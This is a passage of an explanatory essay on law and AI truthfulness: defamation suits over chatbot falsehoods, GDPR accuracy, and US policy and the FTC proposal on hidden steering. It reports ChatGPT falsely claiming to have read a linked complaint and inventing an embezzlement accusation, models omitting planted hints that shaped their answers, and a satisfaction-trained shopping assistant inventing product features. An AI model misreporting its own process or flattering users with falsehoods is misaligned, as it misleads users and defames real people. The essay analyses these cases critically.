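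Wallat and colleagues reply that correctness can be hard to judge. A legal or medical document may be long and complex, and a reader may find a sentence that seems to support the answer but miss a qualification elsewhere. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also warns that unfaithful citations could lead people in these fields to trust incorrect information. A lawyer who knew that the model had based its answer on the cited judgment would have some further reason to trust its reading, though a model can misread a document it has used.

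A system that starts with its answer may also select evidence that agrees with it. Suppose it retrieves five medical studies, and only one supports the treatment it has already chosen. A citation to that study could pass any test of whether the source supports the claim, and a reader who checked only that link would not learn of the other four. Starting with an answer is still a sensible method if the system would have changed its answer had the documents disagreed, because it was then using them to check its memory.

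Faithfulness also matters more when users don't check every link. If citations reliably showed where answers came from, a user could reject an answer that cited an unreliable fan page. With post-rationalization, the link may lead to a reputable register even though the date came from something like the fan page in the training data. The user can still rely on the date if the register contains it, but has to open the register to find out.

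When a user checks a single date in the cited source, the citation's faithfulness adds very little. It adds more when the source is difficult, when other documents disagree or when nobody follows the link. The importance of faithfulness in written reasoning also depends on what the reader needs. A student who wants to learn why an answer is right needs a sound argument, whether or not the model relied on it. But someone checking whether a planted hint or the user's own opinion swayed the model needs an accurate account of the process, because a sound argument for the right answer could hide that influence.

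## False statements about people in defamation and data protection law

In response to a journalist in May 2023, ChatGPT generated the false statements that it had read a legal complaint, which it had no way of opening, and that the complaint accused a radio host of embezzlement. The first statement misreported the chatbot's own process, much as an unfaithful citation does. The second was about the radio host, who sued.

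Two bodies of law, both older than ChatGPT, cover false statements about people. Defamation law protects people's reputations against falsehoods that others read or hear. Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a principle that such information should be accurate.

### An accusation that ChatGPT invented

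The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State over an investigation by his office. The radio host, Mark Walters, had no part in the case. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what followed and quotes the chat logs.

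Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation, gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again with no other text. ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl entered the link once more and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

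Riehl looked up the case number ChatGPT had supplied and found an unrelated case. Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, told him the story was "completely made up". But when Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" by Gottlieb against Walters. The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

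### Why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. He had to show that the company had published a false statement of fact about him to someone else, that it was at fault, and that he could recover damages. Although the accusation was plainly false, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, each sufficient by itself, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

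One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists the reasons. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. OpenAI warned users in several places that ChatGPT could be wrong. Riehl also admitted that he had known the accusation was false.

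The general warnings are the weakest of these reasons because they apply to every answer, true or false. If they kept the accusation from being a statement of fact, they would also keep the accurate summary from being one. ChatGPT would then never state facts, and a content-based account of truthfulness would have nothing to compare with the world. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that OpenAI can't promote ChatGPT's bar exam scores to persuade people that its answers are reliable and then treat those answers as nonsense when someone sues. Cason did not have to decide whether the warnings alone were enough, because Riehl had the real complaint, which a stranger asking ChatGPT about Walters would not have had.

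Cason also found OpenAI not at fault. The ordinary standard is negligence, which compares a publisher with a reasonable publisher of typical skill. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher would have used, and he didn't rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts against such errors "industry-leading". He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a chatbot it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. The legal scholar Eric Goldman quotes much of this part of the order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

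This is a test of OpenAI's process in building ChatGPT and warning its users, not of the steps by which ChatGPT came to name Walters. Truthful AI (2021) proposed a standard of negligent falsehood, under which the question would have been whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised this statement as false. Walters might well have won under that standard, because ChatGPT had replied two prompts earlier that it could not read the document.

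Eric Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. It will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies with fewer resources might not.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, ill will is not required. The rule resembles a belief-based account of truthfulness, except that it concerns the beliefs of people at OpenAI rather than the model's. OpenAI argued that none of its employees knew of the output before Riehl saw it. The same will be true of almost all chatbot output, since no editor reads it before the user does.

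The remaining ground was damages. Georgia law usually presumes that a false accusation of crime causes harm, but Walters had testified that he was not harmed. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which he had to do before claiming punitive damages.

A defamation claim requires both false content and a careless process. If a chatbot calls someone an embezzler without any basis and the accusation happens to be true, the person has no claim. The person also has no claim if the accusation is false but the company took proper care.

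### Claimants who complained first

Walters did not tell OpenAI about the error before he sued. In two later US cases, the claimants say that they warned the company and that the false statements continued.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from the previous ten weeks. According to these outputs, he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, shot a man in the leg, and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. Google does not contend that the outputs are true.

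Starbuck's allegations avoid some of the problems that defeated Walters. He says that a person approached him in 2025 and "expressed belief" that Starbuck had been at the riot, because of what a Google AI tool had stated. He complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and its legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. If he can prove all this, Google will find it harder to argue that no reader took the output as fact or that nobody at the company knew of the problem.

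A company can know about one false statement without knowing about a later one. Starbuck's 2023 complaint concerned a supposed link to a white supremacist, while the lawsuit concerns statements from 2025, and Adams had not seen the letters. The court may eventually have to decide whether a company that knows its chatbot falsely accuses a particular man of crimes is reckless about future false accusations against him. This question seldom arises with newspapers because a person has to write each new article.

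At this stage Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether success was possible, so the ruling doesn't mean that he is likely to win. Google had also agreed to assume, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

Some of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that it included admissions that Google's AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that the admission about users is unreliable because most of the complaint portrays its AI as a source of falsehoods. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge would not rule out that the system can "review and understand its own programming". The experiments with planted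 hints give reason to doubt this, because the models in them often left out what had determined their answers. Google's usage logs and training records would be far better evidence of how many users received the false statements and whether any bias was deliberate.

Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta over a chatbot's claim that he had joined the riot, but he dropped it.

In the other case, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. He alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article did not say so. If he is right, the statement was false about both Keene and its source. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit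 Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued until at least late September. Google had not yet responded to it in the court record. Keene alleges that an Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, which would make it easier to argue that Google knew the claim was false.

Neither claimant has yet proved anything at trial, so Walters's case remains the fullest guide to how a US court treats the evidence. It is a poor guide in one respect, because his claim would have failed for several reasons unconnected with AI.

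### Germany and England

A Munich court took a harder line in 2026, holding Google directly responsible for false claims in an AI Overview and issuing a temporary injunction against them, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The overview wrongly linked two local publishers to scams when people searched for either one and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam". Security Management reports that the court also held that free-speech protection does not extend to these summaries because an algorithm produces them. The way the statements were produced therefore deprived Google of a defence that a human author might have had.

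Google announced it would appeal. Its spokesperson said the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews provide accurate information. This may well be true of the system as a whole, but the publishers had complained about particular statements.

In *AI One Year On*, the lawyer Tedone (2026) considers how an English court might decide a case like Walters's, which none had done at the time of writing. A claimant in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement. It may also be hard to establish how many people saw the statement, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently for each user.

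Tedone expects that as people come to trust chatbots more, it will become harder to argue that no reasonable reader would believe one. If so, improvements in accuracy could make the remaining errors more serious in law. A false accusation from a chatbot that is nearly always right would probably count as a statement of fact, even though it may not if everyone knows the chatbot is unreliable.

### The accuracy principle

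A defamation claim can fail because nobody except the claimant read the false statement. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him, and it made up a story that he had murdered his children. Unless someone else also received the story, it was not published to a third party. The campaign group noyb took up the case as a data protection matter. It has challenged companies that make LLMs, arguing that their systems give out inaccurate information.

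The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. It applies even if the data is not insulting and nobody has believed it or been harmed by it. For example, it covers a wrong date of birth for a politician, which would rarely damage their reputation.

The table compares the two laws for a private individual, leaving aside the special rules for public figures.

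| What the chatbot states | US defamation law | Accurate under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| A false crime, to a reader who believes it, after the company was careless | Company liable | No |
| The same, after the company took reasonable care | Not liable | No |
| A real crime that the chatbot guessed | Not liable | Yes |
| A false crime, but only to the person it is about | Not liable | No |
| A wrong date of birth | Not liable, in most cases | No |

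The last column follows a content account, and process matters only for the duty to take reasonable steps. The two parts are easy to combine for a register. If a clerk mistypes a year of birth, the entry is inaccurate however careful the clerk was, and the reasonable step is to correct it.

An LLM has no such entry. It may give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and then it is unclear which piece of data needs correcting. The accusation against Walters did not return when he tried to reproduce it. A company could prevent more false stories about the Norwegian man by stopping its chatbot from answering any question about him. But this would be abstention rather than correction, since the model might still tend to invent the story, and people who wanted true information about him would get none.

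### Accuracy about one person and accuracy on average

Data protection authorities use "accuracy" in two senses. The first concerns what an organisation records or states about an individual. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that Belgium's authority tells organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal data are accurate in this sense. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, also refers to "statistical accuracy", a model's ability to produce correct outputs or predictions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has consulted on how the accuracy principle applies to the outputs of generative AI and how the accuracy of training data affects them.

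Suppose a chatbot answers one question about each of a million people and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Its statistical accuracy is excellent, but it has still made false statements about 1,000 people. Any of them could complain that the information about them is wrong, and the chatbot's high average accuracy would not refute the complaint. Conversely, a chatbot that is right about only 60 per cent of obscure people may still be accurate about the particular person who asks.

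The two senses are related in practice, because the steps a company can take mostly affect average accuracy. Sweden's authority suggests having the system retrieve documents, setting a confidence threshold below which it should not answer, and having people review its outputs. None of these process improvements guarantees a true answer about a given person, but together they might show that a company had taken reasonable steps.

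A report from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, looks more closely at process when it discusses AI agents. It separates accuracy on the task from accuracy at each step, so that an evaluator can examine the intermediate steps as well as the result. An agent that found the wrong politician's file but happened to report the right date would score well on task accuracy but badly on step accuracy.

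### A legal duty to tell the truth

Defamation and data protection law protect identifiable people, so they may not apply when a chatbot oversimplifies a medical question for millions of users. Nobody's reputation suffers, and no personal data need be wrong. US deception law can protect consumers in general. For Europe, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found few legal duties to tell the truth, most of which applied only to particular sectors, professions or public bodies.

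The harm that concerns them is "careless speech", meaning output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They borrow from Frankfurt's account of bullshit. They think subtle errors are more dangerous than the spectacular inventions that led Walters and Starbuck to sue, because experts and non-experts alike can miss the subtle ones. Over time, they expect such errors to degrade what people know and make it more uniform.

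Wachter and colleagues also trust warnings less than Cason did. They say the notices on chatbots are easy to miss, and argue that companies' advertising encourages people to believe the output.

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on companies that provide general-purpose LLMs, and products built on them, to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models' output with "ground truth" and change their design goals so that models draw on a plural and representative range of sources. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide this work. Because the duty is only to minimise careless speech, a single false answer would not automatically breach it.

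The design part addresses LLMs' tendency to repeat whatever is common in their training text. Wachter and colleagues call LLMs "incidental truth tellers", a description open to the same objections as calling them indifferent to truth. They suggest better data curation, expert feedback, sound benchmarks and audits, and perhaps smaller models.

The two parts of the duty can conflict. A range of sources is valuable on the effects of a minimum wage, where economists disagree. But a person's date of birth has only one right answer, and a representative sample of web pages might favour a common mistake. Someone would have to decide which questions call for a range of views, and people could disagree about that as much as they do about the answers.

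Enforcement would be difficult too. Wachter and colleagues accept that the harms of careless speech are hard to measure, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a company had minimised such speech. Evans and colleagues left misleading truths out of their main standard for a similar reason. The design part may be easier to enforce than the output part, because an auditor can check which sources a company used and whether it consulted experts without identifying every subtle error.

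Wachter and colleagues thought the most promising legal route to such a duty was a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had held Google liable for defamation over its autocomplete suggestions. The Munich ruling, two years after their paper, gives some support to the idea that German courts would treat AI summaries the same way. But it concerned plain falsehoods about two named companies, so it doesn't establish that courts would also police oversimplified answers that harm no one in particular.

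### Harms that accurate answers can cause

*Beyond Accuracy* objects to making accuracy the main aim of regulation. It argues that some of the harm from chatbots involves no factual error and that a narrow focus on accuracy could make this harm worse. Several kinds of output it lists might pass a check of individual facts, including flattery and what it calls a "consensus illusion", in which an answer gives one side of a disagreement and leaves the impression that everyone agrees. For example, a chatbot could accurately report five real studies that found a minimum wage caused no job losses and omit five that found it did.

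A statement about a person can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that an applicant once stood trial for murder, but leaves out the acquittal. The statement is literally accurate, yet the applicant could easily lose the job because of it. Defamation law is better suited to such cases than a check of individual facts, because it covers what a statement implies as well as its literal meaning. The accuracy principle in data protection law could also apply if a regulator judged the information by the impression it gave. Neither law would help with the minimum wage answer, because that answer isn't about anyone.

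The paper's central claim is that stricter accuracy requirements can increase trust in misinformation. This is plausible, because people who find a chatbot right about most things may stop checking it. But the paper supports the claim with conceptual analysis, not an experiment comparing the harm before and after a chatbot improves. Fewer errors reduce the number of falsehoods people believe, while less checking increases it. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and its users go from catching half of the errors to catching none, the share of its answers that are false and believed falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

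*Beyond Accuracy* calls for other safeguards without opposing efforts to make chatbots more accurate. These include systems that express uncertainty, more transparency and oversight by several bodies instead of one. They would do little for the Norwegian man, whose complaint was simply that the story was false. An expression of uncertainty might even have made matters worse, since "he may have murdered his children" is still a terrible thing to say about an innocent man.

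## The US government's definitions of truthful AI output

Wachter and colleagues found few legal duties in Europe that would require a chatbot to tell the truth. The US federal government has since written truthfulness into four policy documents. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on which LLMs federal agencies may buy, and in December the White House budget office issued a memo on how agencies should apply it. The same day, Trump signed a second order, aimed partly at state laws that alter "truthful outputs". That order led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to propose a policy in July 2026 on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers. None of the four documents defines "truthful", so readers have to infer its meaning from what the documents require and allow.

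### What federal agencies may buy

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only LLMs developed in line with two principles. One of these, "truth-seeking", requires an LLM to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". On its ordinary reading, this is a requirement about content. The order also sets requirements about process. The LLM must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

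An answer can meet one kind of demand and fail the other. If a chatbot correctly guesses a politician's date of birth, the answer is true, but the chatbot should have acknowledged that it had no reliable information. If it instead copies the date from a register that contains a typo, the answer is false even though the chatbot had no reason to express doubt. The order doesn't specify which demand prevails, but it requires the budget office to account for technical limitations, which suggests that an agency should not drop a model over an occasional honest mistake.

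The other principle, "ideological neutrality", concerns only the process that produces an output, not whether the output is true. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into an LLM's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent, and only the first is clearly about accuracy. An AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. This is unequal treatment, but refusing to make an image does not involve a false statement. A third produced the claim that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would reject this claim, but it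 is a moral judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements can be true or false.

The two principles can also conflict. The order objects to the incorporation of concepts including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Researchers have studied both, and an LLM that accurately summarised their findings would satisfy the first principle, but a cautious vendor might still worry that the summary violated the second.

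### The evidence that agencies ask for

The budget office's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them an LLM: an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

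An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the system, can ask for further evidence. The memo suggests many kinds, which relate to truthfulness in different ways.

| Evidence | What it can tell an agency |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty | How often the model's answers were true, or matched its apparent beliefs, on a set of questions |
| Training steps that affect factuality | What the developer did to reduce falsehoods |
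| Instructions for questions where information is incomplete or contradictory | Whether the developer told the model to express uncertainty |
| Tests that pair prompts on political topics | Whether the model treats two sides alike |
| Features that make a model cite its sources | Where a user can check an answer |
| Changes made to comply with state or foreign rules | Whether another government influenced the outputs |

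Most of this is evidence about process, and the memo sets no minimum benchmark scores. A vendor could therefore meet the requirements with a model that is often wrong, provided the agency accepted the documents.

Paired prompts are a sensible test for some requests. If a model writes a flattering poem about one party's leader, it should probably write one about the other's. But equal treatment can conflict with truth on factual questions. If one candidate's claim about unemployment is right and the other's is wrong, a model that treats the two claims alike would pass the paired test but mislead users about at least one of them.

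Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must also give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles, so the policy takes some account of individual answers. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

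### The FTC's theory of hidden aims

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, covers more than the AI that the government buys. It directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". According to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order also singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". In the earlier order, Trump had advised against rushing to regulate how privately sold AI models work.

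The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 7 July 2026. Both commissioners voted to seek public comments, which were due by 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. A final version would tell companies how the FTC intends to apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, but it would not be binding law. To win a deception case under Section 5, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or conduct was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered.

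The FTC first argues that companies have led people to expect, through explicit and implicit claims, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Its evidence is mostly marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the slogans "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC accepts that companies promise only to aim for complete accuracy. It also accepts that a system may balance accuracy against other goals, such as keeping an answer short and clear, because users expect this trade-off.

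The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving users if it steers its system towards a hidden goal that competes with their own, because users do not expect this. The proposal's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. A company's motive is no defence, since a distortion that protects its reputation or satisfies a state law can mislead a consumer as much as one that promotes a cause.

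The FTC holds that hallucinations raise no problem in themselves, because they result from the technology's limits and not from a decision to put another goal ahead of the user's. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, points out that a company could still deceive people by overstating its system's accuracy. The FTC also sees no problem in blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

A company can avoid deception by disclosing what its system is for. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, and it must be more prominent the further the system departs from ordinary expectations. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

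### False answers that pass and true answers that do not

The proposal's title refers to accuracy, but its theory is close to the most lenient process account, which prohibits only deliberate distortion. Simple cases show how far the theory departs from a content account.

| What the chatbot does | Content account | FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|
| It guesses a date of birth wrongly because it lacks the information | Untruthful | No violation in itself |
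| It gives a false historical figure because of secret training to favour a cause | Untruthful | May be deceptive |
| It cites only real studies from one side of the minimum wage debate, also because of secret training | Truthful | May be deceptive |
| It cites the same one-sided studies, and the company has prominently disclosed the slant | Truthful | Probably not deceptive |

In the third case every sentence is true, so the narrow standard of Evans and colleagues would allow it. Under the FTC's theory, it could be deceptive because the user wanted an overview of the evidence and received an argument for one side. Under both this theory and the Walters ruling, a chatbot's false statement is not enough by itself to hold the company liable. But the court in Walters asked whether OpenAI had been careful, while the FTC would ask what the company was trying to achieve.

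The law applies to claims that companies make about their models, not to claims that the models make. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) attributes liability to a mismatch between what a company represents and the facts, not to the design itself. A company could sell a chatbot that always argues for vegetarianism, as long as buyers knew what they were getting. The company's own claim has to be true, and that claim is roughly "our system tries to give you the best answer it can". Whether it is true depends on how the system produces its answers, just as a chatbot's claim to have found a date in the official register depends on where it got the date.

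The line between hallucination and steering is less clear than the FTC suggests. In *Notice of Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026), the chief legal officers of 20 states and the District of Columbia warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that any that still occur would then result from design choices. To some extent, hallucinations already result from design choices. Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing. A developer who trains a model to score well on such tests has put the score ahead of the user's interest in knowing when the model is unsure, and few users know that the developer has done so.

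The shopping assistant in the experiment by Liang and colleagues fits the theory even better. After training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction, it often claimed that products had features they lacked. If a company sold such an assistant as a source of reliable advice, immediate satisfaction would be a hidden aim that competed with the customer's own. The FTC's examples are about ideology, but companies are probably tempted more often by commercial aims like this one.

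### Is there an unaltered truthful output?

A law can "require alterations of the truthful outputs" of a model only if the model had truthful outputs to begin with. Critics of the FTC's proposal deny that such a baseline exists. *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a joint comment by the free-expression campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that every model reflects its developers' choices at every stage. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, grants that the FTC's theory is intuitively appealing but objects that it rests on a misunderstanding of how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

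One possible starting point is the training text. The FTC describes AI models as working to "distill all of human knowledge", and a model fresh from pretraining is the closest thing to an unadjusted distillation. The three groups explain that, in the strictest technical sense, such a model is accurate if its probabilities match those of the language in its training text. But a model that copies the text well also copies its mistakes, as GPT-3 did when it predicted bad luck for anyone who smashed a mirror. Even perfectly true text would not prevent hallucinations. Such a model is also nearly useless as a chatbot, because it often fails to stop after answering the question. Developers have to alter it a great deal before it can give users truthful answers.

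If "truthful" instead means matching the world, altering an output does not necessarily make it less truthful. Training GPT-3 to give the right answer about mirrors would alter its output and make it true. A state law would require a company to alter truthful outputs only where complying turned true answers into false ones. As with any content-based account, someone would have to establish the facts for each kind of question, and for many of the outputs that state laws cover, there may be no such facts. A hiring tool's ranking of one applicant above another, for example, is not clearly true or false.

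A third starting point is the output that the same system would have given without the hidden aim. Researchers can sometimes estimate this by comparing versions of a model, as Liang and colleagues did before and after their training. The comparison would show whether the aim changed the answers, but not that the other version was neutral, because developers would still have chosen its training data and the people who rated its answers. Rozado and Tetlock, whose paper the three groups quote, argue that even raters drawn from a broad cross-section of society are likely to reproduce that society's current norms and biases.

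The lack of a neutral default is therefore a serious objection to the phrase in Executive Order 14365 that treats some outputs as truthful until a state interferes. The objection is weaker against the FTC's theory of deception, because the FTC can show that a company misled its users without proving that any version of the model was free of human judgement. It needs to prove that the company had an aim users would not expect and that the aim made a difference they would care about.

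### Does correcting bias make a system less accurate?

The FTC's proposal warns that companies may make their systems less accurate when they adjust them to prevent discrimination. The attorneys general reply that such adjustments often improve accuracy. They cite a genetic tool for predicting disease that works less well for non-white patients because most of its training data came from white people. The gender classifiers that did worst on darker-skinned women had a similar fault. Adding better data about the people a system serves badly would make it both fairer and more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* sides with the attorneys general and accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

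But the attorneys general go too far when they say that none of these modifications reduces accuracy. Suppose a lender's program predicts who will repay a loan. It considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 90 people in one group and 80 in the other would repay. A perfect program approves exactly those people. If a rule requires the program to approve 85 from each group, it must turn down five people who would have repaid and approve five who will not. It gets 10 of 200 cases wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 95 per cent.

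The result could be the opposite if the program had learned from faulty records. For example, a bank's error might have caused five people in the second group to miss payments, leading the program to wrongly treat them as bad risks. It would then approve only 75 people from that group, and correcting the error would raise both its accuracy and the group's approval rate. Whether an adjustment makes a system more or less accurate depends on why the groups' results differ, so neither side can settle the question with a general claim.

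Whether the rule makes outputs less truthful also depends on which output it changes. A lender could keep the program's predictions and change only its own policy on whom to approve. That policy might be unwise or unlawful, but it would not make any prediction false. Much of the dispute about "truthful outputs" concerns such decisions, to which the word "truthful" hardly applies.

### The case for disclosure and the evidence for it

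The best argument for the FTC's approach is that users cannot detect hidden aims. A slanted answer about the minimum wage may read just like a balanced one, and users might notice the slant only by comparing answers to hundreds of questions. Asking the model helps little, since models in the experiments with planted hints often failed to mention the hints that had influenced their answers. The company knows what it trained the system to do, and requiring it to disclose this is less restrictive than a rule about what the system must answer, because the company can keep its design.

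FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical questions. Some critics agree, including Sayyed, whose comment was published by the free-market group TechFreedom. He thinks consumers who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers' objectives were materially different from what those consumers expect.

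Sayyed objects to the FTC's evidence. The FTC cites a report that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90 per cent of the time. That may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how developers train them, since someone can trust a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The slogans are weak evidence too, because US law generally treats vague boasts as puffery that nobody takes literally. Sayyed wants surveys or consumer tests for each company's claims. The FTC's suggestion that companies secretly train models to distort facts rests mainly on one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also examined what the major AI providers promise, concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

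These are good reasons for the FTC to collect more evidence, which it can demand from companies. They don't show that hidden steering is harmless or rare, and few consumers will ever complain about steering that works.

Disclosure may also be harder than it sounds. A developer pursues many aims at once, and a notice that listed them all would go unread. Arnold & Porter ask whether it would be enough for a company to state that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. They also ask about businesses that adapt another company's model and may not know what aims went into it. Steptoe (2026), another law firm, suggests that companies check whether their public statements about accuracy match the objectives they actually optimise their models for. This check would be useful whatever happens to the proposal.

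### Should the government decide what is accurate?

The three free-expression groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. A federal agency would declare that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. The groups think almost everyone would call this an outrage, and that replacing the newspaper with an AI model makes no difference under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Later commissioners could use the same power against what a model tells people about vaccines or climate science. Evans and colleagues feared this kind of political capture.

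The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accuses the FTC of acting as an "arbiter of truth". It points out that in February 2026 the FTC used very similar reasoning to warn Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, makes a distinction that the newspaper comparison leaves out, between uses of AI models that are speech or editorial activity protected by the First Amendment and uses that are not. A program that screens job applicants is much less like a newspaper than a chatbot that discusses history is.

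The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. If a company states that its chatbot has no political aims and its training instructions show otherwise, the FTC could prove deception without deciding any question of history. This advantage of a process account disappears if the FTC infers political aims from the chatbot's answers, because it would then have to decide which answers were distorted.

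The choice of which aims to pursue is political in any case. Sayyed notes that the proposal's examples all concern "equity", avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". (A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group more than others, even unintentionally.) A footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce unprotected content, although an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. Sayyed accepts that the exemptions may be good policy but finds no basis for them in the law of deception, unless the FTC has evidence that consumers expect one kind of steering and not the other. Consumers may well have different expectations, since most people would be less surprised by a chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack than by one that alters historical facts. A survey could test this.

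Sayyed would limit the theory to claims that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. He argues that there is no single best output against which to measure distortion in advice about a marriage or a judgement on a contested historical question. The narrower version would be much easier to apply fairly, but it would miss some of what worries the FTC, since a company that made no specific promise about its history answers could slant them without breaking the rule.

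### Colorado's law

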